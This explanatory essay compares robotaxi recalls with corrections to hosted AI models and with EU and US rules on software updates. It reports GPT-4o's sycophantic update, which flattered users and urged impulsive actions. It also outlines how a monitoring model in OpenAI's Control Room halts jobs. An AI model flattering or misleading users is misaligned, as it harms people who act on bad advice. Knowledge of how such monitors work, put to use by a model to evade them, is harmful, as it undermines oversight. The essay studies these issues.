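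Incidents also followed the freeway recall, although all driverless cars had the remedy by 29 June 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car appeared to try to get round a police traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic on a freeway. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May.

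Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes, but it had no software remedy ready. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributes the problem to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. The company may have good technical reasons to treat this as a separate defect from the one in June, but the difference matters little to a road worker.

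Waymo filed another recall the same day, this time for a problem it had already fixed. One of its cars had been following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed.

A company that owns every robotaxi can reach all of them quickly, but its engineers still have to find the cause of a fault, correct it without disturbing something else, and test the fix in situations they may not have anticipated. Unlike a mechanic, who can inspect a new brake hose after replacing a cracked one, engineers who change a driving model can only estimate how often it will fail, and rare failures may take months on the road to appear.

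### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had the same kind of control over its fleet. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. By then, the California DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company had paused driverless service nationwide.

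The DMV also accused Cruise of failing at first to show it video of the car dragging the woman. Cruise disputed the accusation. A company that owns every car also holds the recordings, so a regulator may depend on it for the evidence as well as the remedy. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

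Tesla, by contrast, has sold most of its cars to private owners, though it can update them remotely. In December 2023 it recalled about two million vehicles in the United States over Autopilot, its driver assistance system, which NHTSA thought did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update, but it still had to write to the owners because they held the cars and the remedy was meant to keep them attentive.

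NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received the update. It noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. Remote updating spared owners a trip to the dealership but left them some control over the remedy. Waymo's passengers can't decline or undo a safety update. In both cases, though, the regulator had to ask whether the new software had solved the problem in the cars that received it.

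Under American recall law, a carmaker that fixes a defect remotely must still notify the cars' owners, unless it owns the cars itself. A company that moved from selling cars to running them as taxis would no longer have to send recall letters, even if the software and its defects stayed the same.

### Who still needs to know

Waymo owns its cars, so it can repair them without sending a recall letter. But recall letters also serve to warn owners about a defect, and the people who could use a warning about Waymo's cars, such as passengers, don't own them and so wouldn't receive a letter.

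A passenger can choose another way to travel or ask for a route that avoids freeways. Waymo's passengers don't get a copy of any recall letter, as someone who leases a car does, but they are easier to reach than most car owners because they book through an app. Until a recall remedy is complete, the app could show a short notice before each ride. This would cost little, but passengers would soon ignore all the notices if they also got one for every corrected fault.

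Other road users are harder to reach. A construction crew or a child waiting for a school bus has no account with Waymo, so they depend on public notice and on institutions that can act for them. A highway department can put a heavier barrier across a closed ramp, and a school can tell its bus drivers to hold children back until a driverless car has clearly stopped and stayed stopped. Road users and these institutions need the information while the danger exists, so a report that arrives after a successful fix is of little use as a warning.

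A public recall can still help outsiders check whether the fix worked. The Austin school bus in the NTSB's account had stop-arm cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, so the district could document violations after the update without relying on Waymo's logs. A district that knows the date and purpose of a fix can look for later failures and tell the regulator. If Waymo or NHTSA kept the recall private, a district might not connect a new violation with the earlier defect.

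Regulators need recall reports to cover more than the number of repaired vehicles. NHTSA normally follows a recall through quarterly reports, and in its letters to Waymo it counts the first report from the quarter in which the company notifies purchasers. It is unclear when reporting begins if there are no purchasers to notify. If every vehicle is repaired before the first report is due, the completion rate would give the agency nothing to follow. For a fleet, reports on the failure rate, new incidents and any changes to the operating limits would be more useful.

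California's DMV has a stronger position than NHTSA because Waymo needs its permit to operate. Waymo kept driving after the school bus recall while NHTSA investigated whether the remedy was adequate, but it has to show the DMV that its corrective action is effective before its cars can return to California's freeways. In April 2026, the state adopted new rules that strengthen its oversight and enforcement, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This kind of permit condition suits a fleet well because the company can comply at once and a regulator can see whether driverless cars are still on the freeway.

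Even so, the DMV did not announce the freeway ban until 17 November, six days after it took effect (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo's pause in other states came days after the DMV's finding (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In the meantime, a passenger or road worker in Phoenix could have been on a freeway with these cars without knowing that California considered them an imminent hazard on its own freeways.

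## Correcting a model that runs on the provider's servers

A company that hosts its model can change it for everyone at once, much as Waymo updates its whole fleet. It can also make smaller changes than a carmaker can, such as blocking one customer or slowing the service for a week. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these measures into five kinds and describes how a company should prepare to use them. Someone who runs their own copy of an open-source model can ignore a cap on prompts, and the paper leaves such models out because these restrictions are "largely unenforceable" there.

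### Five kinds of correction

- Limits on users: the provider blocks particular people or groups, or keeps the model open only to customers on an approved list.
- Limits on frequency: it caps the number of prompts a user can send, or the number of applications that can run on the model.
- Limits on capabilities: it filters dangerous outputs, reduces how much text the model can take into account at once, stops customers from fine-tuning it, or trains it to avoid certain answers.
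- Limits on uses: it forbids high-stakes applications, offers only narrower versions of the model, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown: it takes the model off the market, cuts power to the machines that run it, or destroys it.

A provider can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly cap on customers' prompts, and people then use the model to run agents that steal trade secrets and destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the attackers and adding safeguards before it lifts the cap.

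Narrow restrictions harm innocent customers less than a shutdown does, but the provider needs to know more to apply them. It can't enforce a ban on a dangerous use unless it knows what its customers do with the model. It probably needs another company's help to block a person who reaches the model through that company's app.

O'Brien and colleagues also divide the work into four stages, adapted from the way security teams respond to cyberattacks. In the first stage, preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting and decides who may order a shutdown, including outside working hours. It also agrees with customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. During monitoring, staff look for trouble in logs, user reports, news stories and repeated tests of the live model, and separate real incidents from false alarms.

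In the execution stage, the developer contains the harm and remedies its cause. If someone is using the model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can contain the incident by disabling that person's account. If the design is already circulating, containment has failed, but the developer can still retrain the model so that it doesn't help anyone else do the same. In the follow-up stage, the developer tests the repair, decides whether to restore the service, tells customers and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

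### Prompts, filters, versions and weights

The quickest corrections usually don't change the model itself. The provider can rewrite the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before the user's message, to tell a chatbot not to flatter people, for example. It can also tighten the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. To return to an earlier version, the provider replaces the current weights with saved ones. Producing corrected weights requires new training, in which the provider shows the model better answers, or scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

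The speeds in this table are rough estimates, apart from those for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

| Change | Speed | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours; the same night for GPT-4o | The model's underlying tendency, which may reappear in a long or unusual conversation |
| Stricter filter | Hours if the filter exists, longer if the provider must build one | The model's ability to produce the bad output, which a user may get by disguising the request |
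| Return to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Any fault the earlier version shares |
| New weights | Days to months, including tests | Abilities that the training suppressed but did not remove |

Changing the system prompt in the provider's own app does not correct the model for businesses that use it through an API and write their own prompts. Rolling back to an earlier version loses the newer version's improvements. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider may need to withdraw the earlier version too if it is unclear whether that version has the same fault.

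Even new weights may not fully fix a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback, a standard way to make models safer, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them. Someone may later find a way to bring that ability out.

### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

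OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before launch. It decided to trust the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

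The correction then went as follows:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour fell short and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

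According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on the Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that the company was still working on restoring it for paying users.

OpenAI used the system prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared a fuller correction. This was sensible, and few makers of physical products could have done anything similar over a weekend. But OpenAI took about three days from the first release to recognise the problem, and only about one to switch versions. Better tests before launch would have saved more time than a faster switch.

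Besides rolling back the model, OpenAI said it would refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, so it evidently did not consider the old version a complete fix. The rollback also would not have helped someone who had asked ChatGPT that Saturday whether to stop taking a medicine and been encouraged to do so. In its account, OpenAI mentions no attempt to contact people who might have acted on bad advice.

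### Grok and Claude Fable 5

xAI had to correct its chatbot Grok more than once in January 2026. Users of X had been asking it to undress people in photographs, and researchers found that it was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026), aiming to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool.

This restriction only changed who could make the images. Aaj English TV reported that the following Wednesday, Grok was still privately producing sexually charged images on request. xAI then announced a limit on the capability itself, which prevented the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The broadcaster DW also quotes the company as saying it had blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

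xAI could probably have limited the capability first. A filter that blocked too many harmless pictures for a few days would have been a nuisance, but a smaller one than five more days of these images. None of the restrictions could retrieve pictures that people had already saved or shared.

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 much more abruptly. It released the model, its most capable for the general public, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a US government export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

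Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The company complied, although it disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It had heard only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it said other companies' models could do the same.

The directive formally limited only who could use the model. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attributes the resulting shutdown for everyone to the directive's scope. A provider seldom knows the citizenship of everyone who uses a customer's account. If governments want narrower corrections, they will have to choose criteria that providers can check.

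The suspension contained the risk by removing access, but it did not fix the alleged weakness. If the government's concern was sound, Anthropic would still have had to change the model or its filters.

### How fast a provider can stop a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the halt system covers "every research inference workload", meaning any task in which a model produces output for the company's research, including training and testing agents and processing data. The 35-second figure therefore doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI could turn off ChatGPT.

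*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes how OpenAI's Control Room can stop a running job. A monitoring model inspects another model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to the control system. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the permission check uses a cache, a temporary data store. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the control system is working again.

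OpenAI says that its public services run on a more centralised system, with separate means of taking a model offline in an emergency. The company may be able to stop them just as quickly, but the 35-second figure is not evidence of that. Stopping a public service, unlike stopping an experiment, may also interrupt hospitals and businesses that are using it.

The 35 seconds also start only when someone, or a monitoring system, decides to intervene. In the GPT-4o case, an instant switch would have saved about one day out of five. A halt cannot undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has deleted a customer's files or sent an email, stopping its next output prevents further damage, but the customer still has to deal with the first mistake.

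### Customers who depend on one version

Many businesses don't want a model to change without warning. A company may have spent months testing how a particular version summarises medical notes, and an update that improves the model for most people could make those summaries worse. Providers therefore let customers "pin" a version, meaning the customer's software requests it by name and keeps getting it after newer ones appear.

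A pinned version keeps its defects. The provider can correct it in place, which breaks the promise that the version won't change, or release a corrected version and wait for customers to switch. Waiting resembles a car recall, because some customers will put off the work. Unlike a carmaker, though, the provider can end the delay by setting a date to turn the old version off. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 among the shutdowns in a period of less than two weeks.

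For a serious defect, the provider could use the same process with a much shorter deadline. The length of the deadline depends on what customers can use instead. An online shop can probably manage without its chatbot for a day, but an emergency service that uses a model to sort calls needs a replacement before the provider withdraws the old version. This is why O'Brien and colleagues want providers and customers to agree on fallbacks in advance.

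When other products depend on a hosted model, its provider also has a reason to delay shutting it down. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which produced false information, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. They worry that companies will hesitate more when a shutdown would break their customers' products, send some of those customers to competitors and expose the company to legal claims.

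A provider that has promised in a contract to keep its service running for a minimum share of the time may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions for emergencies and state in advance that the provider may restrict or withdraw a model. These terms seem easy to add, though they can't remove the provider's fear of losing business to a less careful rival.

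A rushed correction can also create a new fault. OpenAI took about 24 hours to complete its rollback, partly to avoid introducing further problems. Tightening a filter has a more predictable drawback, because filters that catch more dangerous requests also tend to block more harmless ones. A filter that stops a criminal from writing malware may also stop a security engineer from defending against it. The provider cannot tell whether the correction has done more good than harm until it has measured both effects.

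### Changes that users cannot see

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that it had included too little information in its release notes. Users noticed anyway because the model's flattery was obvious. A less obvious change could go unnoticed for much longer.

From its first day, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers when it detected certain requests about advanced AI development, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document, which described the measure as "not visible to the user". When Fable restricted a request about cybersecurity or biology, it openly sent the user to a less powerful model.

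Researchers and developers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within a day or so and apologised. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would now go visibly to another model, Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for a refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself and warned that its filters might block more harmless requests by mistake while it refined them.

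This was a planned restriction, not the repair of a defect, but a provider could repair a defect in the same hidden way. Users would be unlikely to notice. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one poor answer does not show that the model has changed. A customer could run a fixed set of questions every week and compare the results, but most test sets would miss a change as small as Anthropic's hidden limits, which it estimated would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

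The episode also shows that a provider can disclose a policy without disclosing when it applies. A researcher who had read all 319 pages still would not have known whether a particular answer was the model's best attempt. Disclosure that an answer has been filtered or weakened is most useful when it comes with that answer.

### Whether a silent fix is a remedy

A provider can make a model safer without announcing the fix. If OpenAI had restored the earlier version of GPT-4o without telling users, people who used ChatGPT the next day would have been just as well protected. Such a fix should count as a patch, but not as a full remedy when the defect may already have hurt someone, because people who had already acted on bad advice would not learn from the fix that the advice was bad.

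American vehicle law already separates repair from disclosure. Waymo still had to file its school bus recall after it had repaired every car. A hosted AI provider can repair its model even more easily because customers don't have to install anything. People outside the company might therefore never learn about the defect, which strengthens the case for a separate duty to disclose it.

Disclosure also helps people the defect never harmed. A business may have added a workaround that causes trouble once the fault is fixed. Outside researchers who know the purpose of a fix can also check whether it works, as Austin's school district could check Waymo's. Researchers may find that the fix fails in another language, or that it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

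Providers can reasonably leave trivial changes unannounced and delay some details, but they should eventually disclose any defect that could have led someone to lose money or come to harm. They adjust hosted models often, and users would ignore constant notices, just as robotaxi passengers would. Attackers could also use a detailed notice to exploit a weakness that the provider hasn't fully fixed. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes avoid alerting an intruder while they study what the intruder is doing.

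A provider should have to disclose a fix when the defect could have caused harm outside the conversation, or when the fix noticeably changes answers that customers rely on. The notice should give the affected versions, the dates when the defect was live and the kinds of answer it affected. A clinic that used the model to summarise medical notes could then find the summaries from those dates and check them against the originals.

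## The legal duty to supply software updates

OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o voluntarily. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), however, will soon require companies that sell digital products in the EU to look for security flaws for years after the sale and to supply the fixes free. The CRA excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own rules on updates. Those rules instead address the danger that an update may change a product the authorities have already approved.

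### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software together with any remote data processing it needs to work, such as the server behind a smart doorbell. The product's intended or foreseeable use must include a data connection to a device or network. The category includes routers, connected toys, web browsers and phone apps.

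The manufacturer sets a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must last at least five years, unless people will probably stop using the product sooner, and the buyer must be able to see the month and year in which it ends. During the support period the manufacturer must:

- keep a record of the software components in the product;
- test the product's security regularly;
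- fix vulnerabilities without delay;
- send out security updates free of charge, with advice on what users should do, though a business customer can agree to other terms for a tailor-made product.

Manufacturers must keep each security update available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later. Where automatic updates are appropriate, manufacturers must turn them on by default, but users can postpone them or switch them off. As in a car recall, the manufacturer must supply the remedy and the owner can decline it. A manufacturer that supplies no updates may have to pay compensation under separate liability law.

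Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must provide security updates separately from new features, so that users don't have to accept a redesign to get a fix. For an AI product, this is easy if the fix is a new filter but much harder if it is a new set of weights, because retraining can change answers unrelated to the flaw.

A manufacturer that has substantially modified its software can stop fixing the old version if users can move to the latest one for free, with no additional hardware or software costs. According to Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a consultancy's summary of the Commission's guidance, having to buy new hardware counts as an additional cost, but staff time and testing after an update do not. If a company sells a transcription program with a speech model inside, and the next version needs a faster graphics card, the company must keep fixing the old version for customers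 who would have to buy the card, but not for a clinic that already has one and would only have to spend a month retesting the program.

These duties concern only vulnerabilities, which the CRA defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. If hidden text on a web page can make an AI assistant send a user's files to a stranger, that is a vulnerability. GPT-4o's flattery would not count, because it could harm users without any attacker. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, especially when someone jailbreaks a model on their own computer and the harm falls on somebody else.

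The CRA applies large parts of the EU's general product safety regulation to the non-cybersecurity risks of products with digital elements, unless another EU product law sets specific safety requirements for those products. This strengthens the case that the regulation, including its recall duties, covers downloadable consumer software, although its definition of a product does not mention software.

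The CRA entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The duties to support products and supply updates apply from 11 December 2027. They cover a product already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it later.

This transition rule is more lenient for software than for hardware. Star explains that each physical device reaches the market on its own date, whereas every copy of a software version counts as reaching the market when the company first offers that version commercially. If a company released a program in November 2027, people could download that version for years without the update duties ever applying to it.

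### Online services, downloads and open-source software

It was unclear at first whether the CRA covered online services. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), from a technology industry association, pointed out that the introductory recitals seemed to exclude cloud services, while the text itself could be read to include them. The Commission adopted guidance on 27 July 2026 that largely settles the matter. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that software counts as a product only if users download, install or otherwise receive it and operate it on their side. Software that people only use remotely, for example through a browser, is generally outside the CRA.

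The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. National authorities will still use the guidance as their reference point, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the law.

An online service can still come under the CRA as part of another product. The recitals give the example of a phone app that needs a service developed by the app's manufacturer. The CRA covers both because the app would not work without the service.

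The CRA covers downloadable software that a company supplies commercially, even at no charge. The manufacturer's duties do not apply to free and open-source software that nobody makes money from, because publishing it is not a commercial activity. Software counts as free and open-source if its source code is openly shared and its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. According to Orrick, the publisher can lose this exemption by using the software to make money from other products or services, or by requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising. Asking for donations or offering paid support separately does not normally remove the exemption.

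The CRA also creates the role of open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable, without being its manufacturer. It must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. It does not have to provide five years of security updates, and the authorities cannot fine it. Orrick adds that a company offering both a paid and a free version of its open-source software has only a steward's duties for the free one, and that an individual who publishes a free version has none.

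A website does not become a distributor merely by hosting open-source software. This would help Hugging Face, at least for files it stores but does not itself supply commercially.

### Whether a file of weights is a product

The CRA does not mention model weights. It defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) says computer code can generally mean machine code, the instructions a processor executes directly, or source code, the instructions a programmer writes. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program reads. One of the CRA's recitals also refers to "software and data" that people share openly, which suggests that the drafters distinguished data from software.

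On this reading, a bare file of weights is not a product with digital elements. The best argument against this reading is that weights determine the model's behaviour much as written instructions determine the behaviour of an ordinary program, and a chatbot program is useless without them. Under the same draft, whether software belongs to a product depends on whether the product needs it to perform its intended functions, regardless of how it is delivered. That test helps when a company supplies a program and its weights as two downloads, but it helps less when the company publishes the weights alone, because the test presupposes a product for them to belong to.

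The literal reading is probably stronger for a bare file. Once a company packages the weights with a program that runs them, it has supplied software, and leaving the weights out of the security assessment would make little sense. Many open-weight releases fall between these cases because they include a few short scripts for loading the model. According to Orrick, the Commission may issue further guidance on how the CRA interacts with the AI Act, which would be a good place to settle the question.

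If weights did count as software, the open-source exemption might not protect their publisher. A release that omits some of the code, or whose licence restricts some uses, may not meet the CRA's definition of free and open-source software. A company that published such a model for free to attract customers to its paid cloud service could then have a manufacturer's full duties. Depending on whether weights count as software, a company like Alibaba could therefore owe no updates or at least five years of them.

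### Downloaded models inside the law, hosted models outside it

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to a model depends on how people get the model. As a result, the Act can cover a released model that its provider has little power to change but exclude a hosted model that its provider could fix quickly.

| How people get the model | Position under the CRA |
|---|---|
| Through a browser, with the model on the provider's servers | Outside |
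| Through the provider's own app, with the model on the provider's servers | The app is covered, and so is the service it needs |
| Through another company's app, which calls the provider's API | The app is covered; its maker must vet the model service, which stays outside the app's own assessment |
| In a commercial program that runs on the user's computer | The program is covered, almost certainly with the model inside it |
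| As unmonetised free and open-source software | Outside, or subject to a steward's lighter duties |
| As a bare file of weights | Unsettled, but probably outside |

Under the CRA, a chatbot sold as a program that runs offline after installation comes with a support period and a legal duty to supply security updates, while the same chatbot offered only on a website does not. The distinction weakens when the provider also offers an app. ChatGPT, for example, is available through a browser and through OpenAI's phone app, which cannot answer without OpenAI's servers. The CRA would therefore cover the service for app users. Since a fix on the servers normally reaches everyone, browser users would benefit too.

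A company that builds a model into its own product has these duties whether it uses a commercial API or an open-source model. *AI in every product*, an article by the law firm CMS, notes that this choice has little effect on the legal implications. If the company finds a vulnerability in an open-source component, it must tell whoever maintains the component, address the vulnerability in its own product and share any fix it has written.

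A support period makes sense for products that people hold, because a downloaded program keeps working, with its flaws, after its maker stops maintaining it. A hosted service works only while somebody runs it, so once the provider shuts it down, nobody can use the defective version. This argument for treating hosted services differently is weaker when a provider keeps an old version running for customers who have pinned it but delays repairing it.

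Other EU rules cover hosted services. The CRA's recitals refer to the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that applies to cloud computing providers of medium size and above. NIS2 requires these providers to manage risks to their networks and systems, including by handling vulnerabilities, but it doesn't set a support period for each version of a service.

The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models whether they host or release the models. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that providers must give information to companies that want to build the model into their AI systems. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* describes exemptions for openly licensed models that meet transparency conditions. It also describes an additional duty on providers of the most advanced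 models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Mitigating a risk may well require a patch, but the AI Act doesn't require providers to give users free updates for a fixed number of years.

The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and digital services gives consumers who use hosted services a closer equivalent. It requires a trader to supply the updates needed to keep a service in line with the contract and with what a consumer can reasonably expect. For a subscription, this duty lasts for the full term. It covers more than security updates, and it can apply when consumers provide personal data instead of paying. A subscriber could at least argue that a chatbot that encourages dangerous decisions falls short of what a consumer can reasonably expect. A business that buys access through an API has to rely on its contract.

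Hosted models are still regulated, but the CRA's scope favours them in one respect, because a provider that offers only a website has no five-year duty to fix vulnerabilities.

### Updates to approved vehicles

UN Regulation 156 sets international rules for software updates to vehicles. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, whereas in Europe an authority must approve each vehicle type before the carmaker can sell it. A later software change could make a car differ from the approved type.

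The regulation controls how a carmaker issues updates but doesn't oblige it to issue any. The carmaker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for planning, checking, recording and delivering updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker must identify the vehicles that will receive it, check that the update is compatible with their hardware and other software, and assess whether it affects any approved system.

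If the update would change something the approval covers, such as how the steering or brakes perform, the carmaker must go back to the authority. The authority may extend the existing approval or require a new one. The carmaker can normally release an update to the music player without going back to the authority.

A version identifier called the RXSWIN links a car's software to its approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so R157SWIN identifies the software relevant to the car's approval for automated lane keeping. When a software change leads to an extended or new approval, the carmaker must change the identifier. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and compare it with the approval records.

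Users of hosted models often lack such a reliable identifier. OpenAI's sycophantic update changed GPT-4o's behaviour while the model's name in ChatGPT stayed the same. People who download weights can calculate a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, to confirm that their copy is identical to the one the provider tested.

The UN regulation also requires that if a remote update fails, the car can return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The carmaker must tell the user what an update is for, roughly how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable in the meantime.

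A software release introduced Waymo's school bus defect, which is the kind of problem these rules aim to prevent. Under similar rules, Waymo would have had to record which approved functions the release affected. It might still have missed the fault, because a change in how software predicts other road users' movements has no obvious connection with school buses.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

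An American company that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally needs the FDA's permission again before it sells the new version. This works for a hip implant, but developers may want to retrain AI software every few months. In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

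A plan has three parts. The company describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the model, including the performance the new version must reach. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, provided that the updated software finds at least as many strokes as before in a separate set of test images, with no more false alarms. If a retrained version fails the test, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company also wants the software to recommend treatment, it must apply to the FDA again, because that would change what the device is for.

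Congress also let the FDA require that a plan include notification requirements if the device does not work as intended after a planned change. Under a comparable rule in the AI Act for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment.

These plans work best when the developer can say what will change and how to measure it. They would be harder to write for a general chatbot, since one round of training can affect its medical advice, its jokes and its computer code. A plan based on the tests OpenAI used before the GPT-4o update would probably have allowed the release, since none of them specifically measured sycophancy.

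### Makers who stop updating and updates that do harm

The CRA's support period mainly addresses the risk that makers will abandon products people still use. UN Regulation 156 and the FDA's plans address the risk that a maker will alter an approved product for the worse. The CRA also covers this second risk by requiring the manufacturer to assess a product again if a change goes beyond what it assessed and makes the product less secure, or if the change alters the product's purpose. Star gives the example of a "remember me" option at login, a small feature that counts as a substantial modification because it stores access credentials that a thief could steal. A larger patch that only closes a security hole usually doesn't count.

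The concern about harmful updates applies most to hosted models. Their providers update them often for commercial reasons, and a bad change can reach every user within days. No authority has approved most of these models, so there is no approved version to compare an update with. A hosted provider can also abandon customers by switching off the version they use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, became available in September 2025 and is due to shut down around the start of December 2026. That is far short of five years, though customers can usually move to a newer model.

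Harmful updates are also a concern for robotaxi fleets, where the physical danger is greater. Waymo already has good reason to keep its software current while its cars carry passengers, so a rule modelled on UN Regulation 156 would suit it better than a minimum support period. This would be especially true if the company also had to show that each release did not make the cars worse at tasks they already handled well.

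The greater danger with open-weight models is that the developer stops updating them. A developer may lose interest in an old model once it has released a better one, while businesses keep using the old model because it is cheap and they have already tested it. A bad update can't affect their copies unless they install it, but they may download a derivative that somebody else has made less safe. For software the CRA covers, anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part they changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security.

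When a model runs on customers' own devices and accepts remote updates, as Gemini Nano does in Chrome, its provider could stop maintaining it while people still rely on it, or suddenly replace it with a worse one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) classes browsers as "important" products, which face stricter assessment. From December 2027, the CRA will require Google to support new versions of Chrome that it places on the market and to reassess them after any substantial modification.

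## What can be remedied after weights are published

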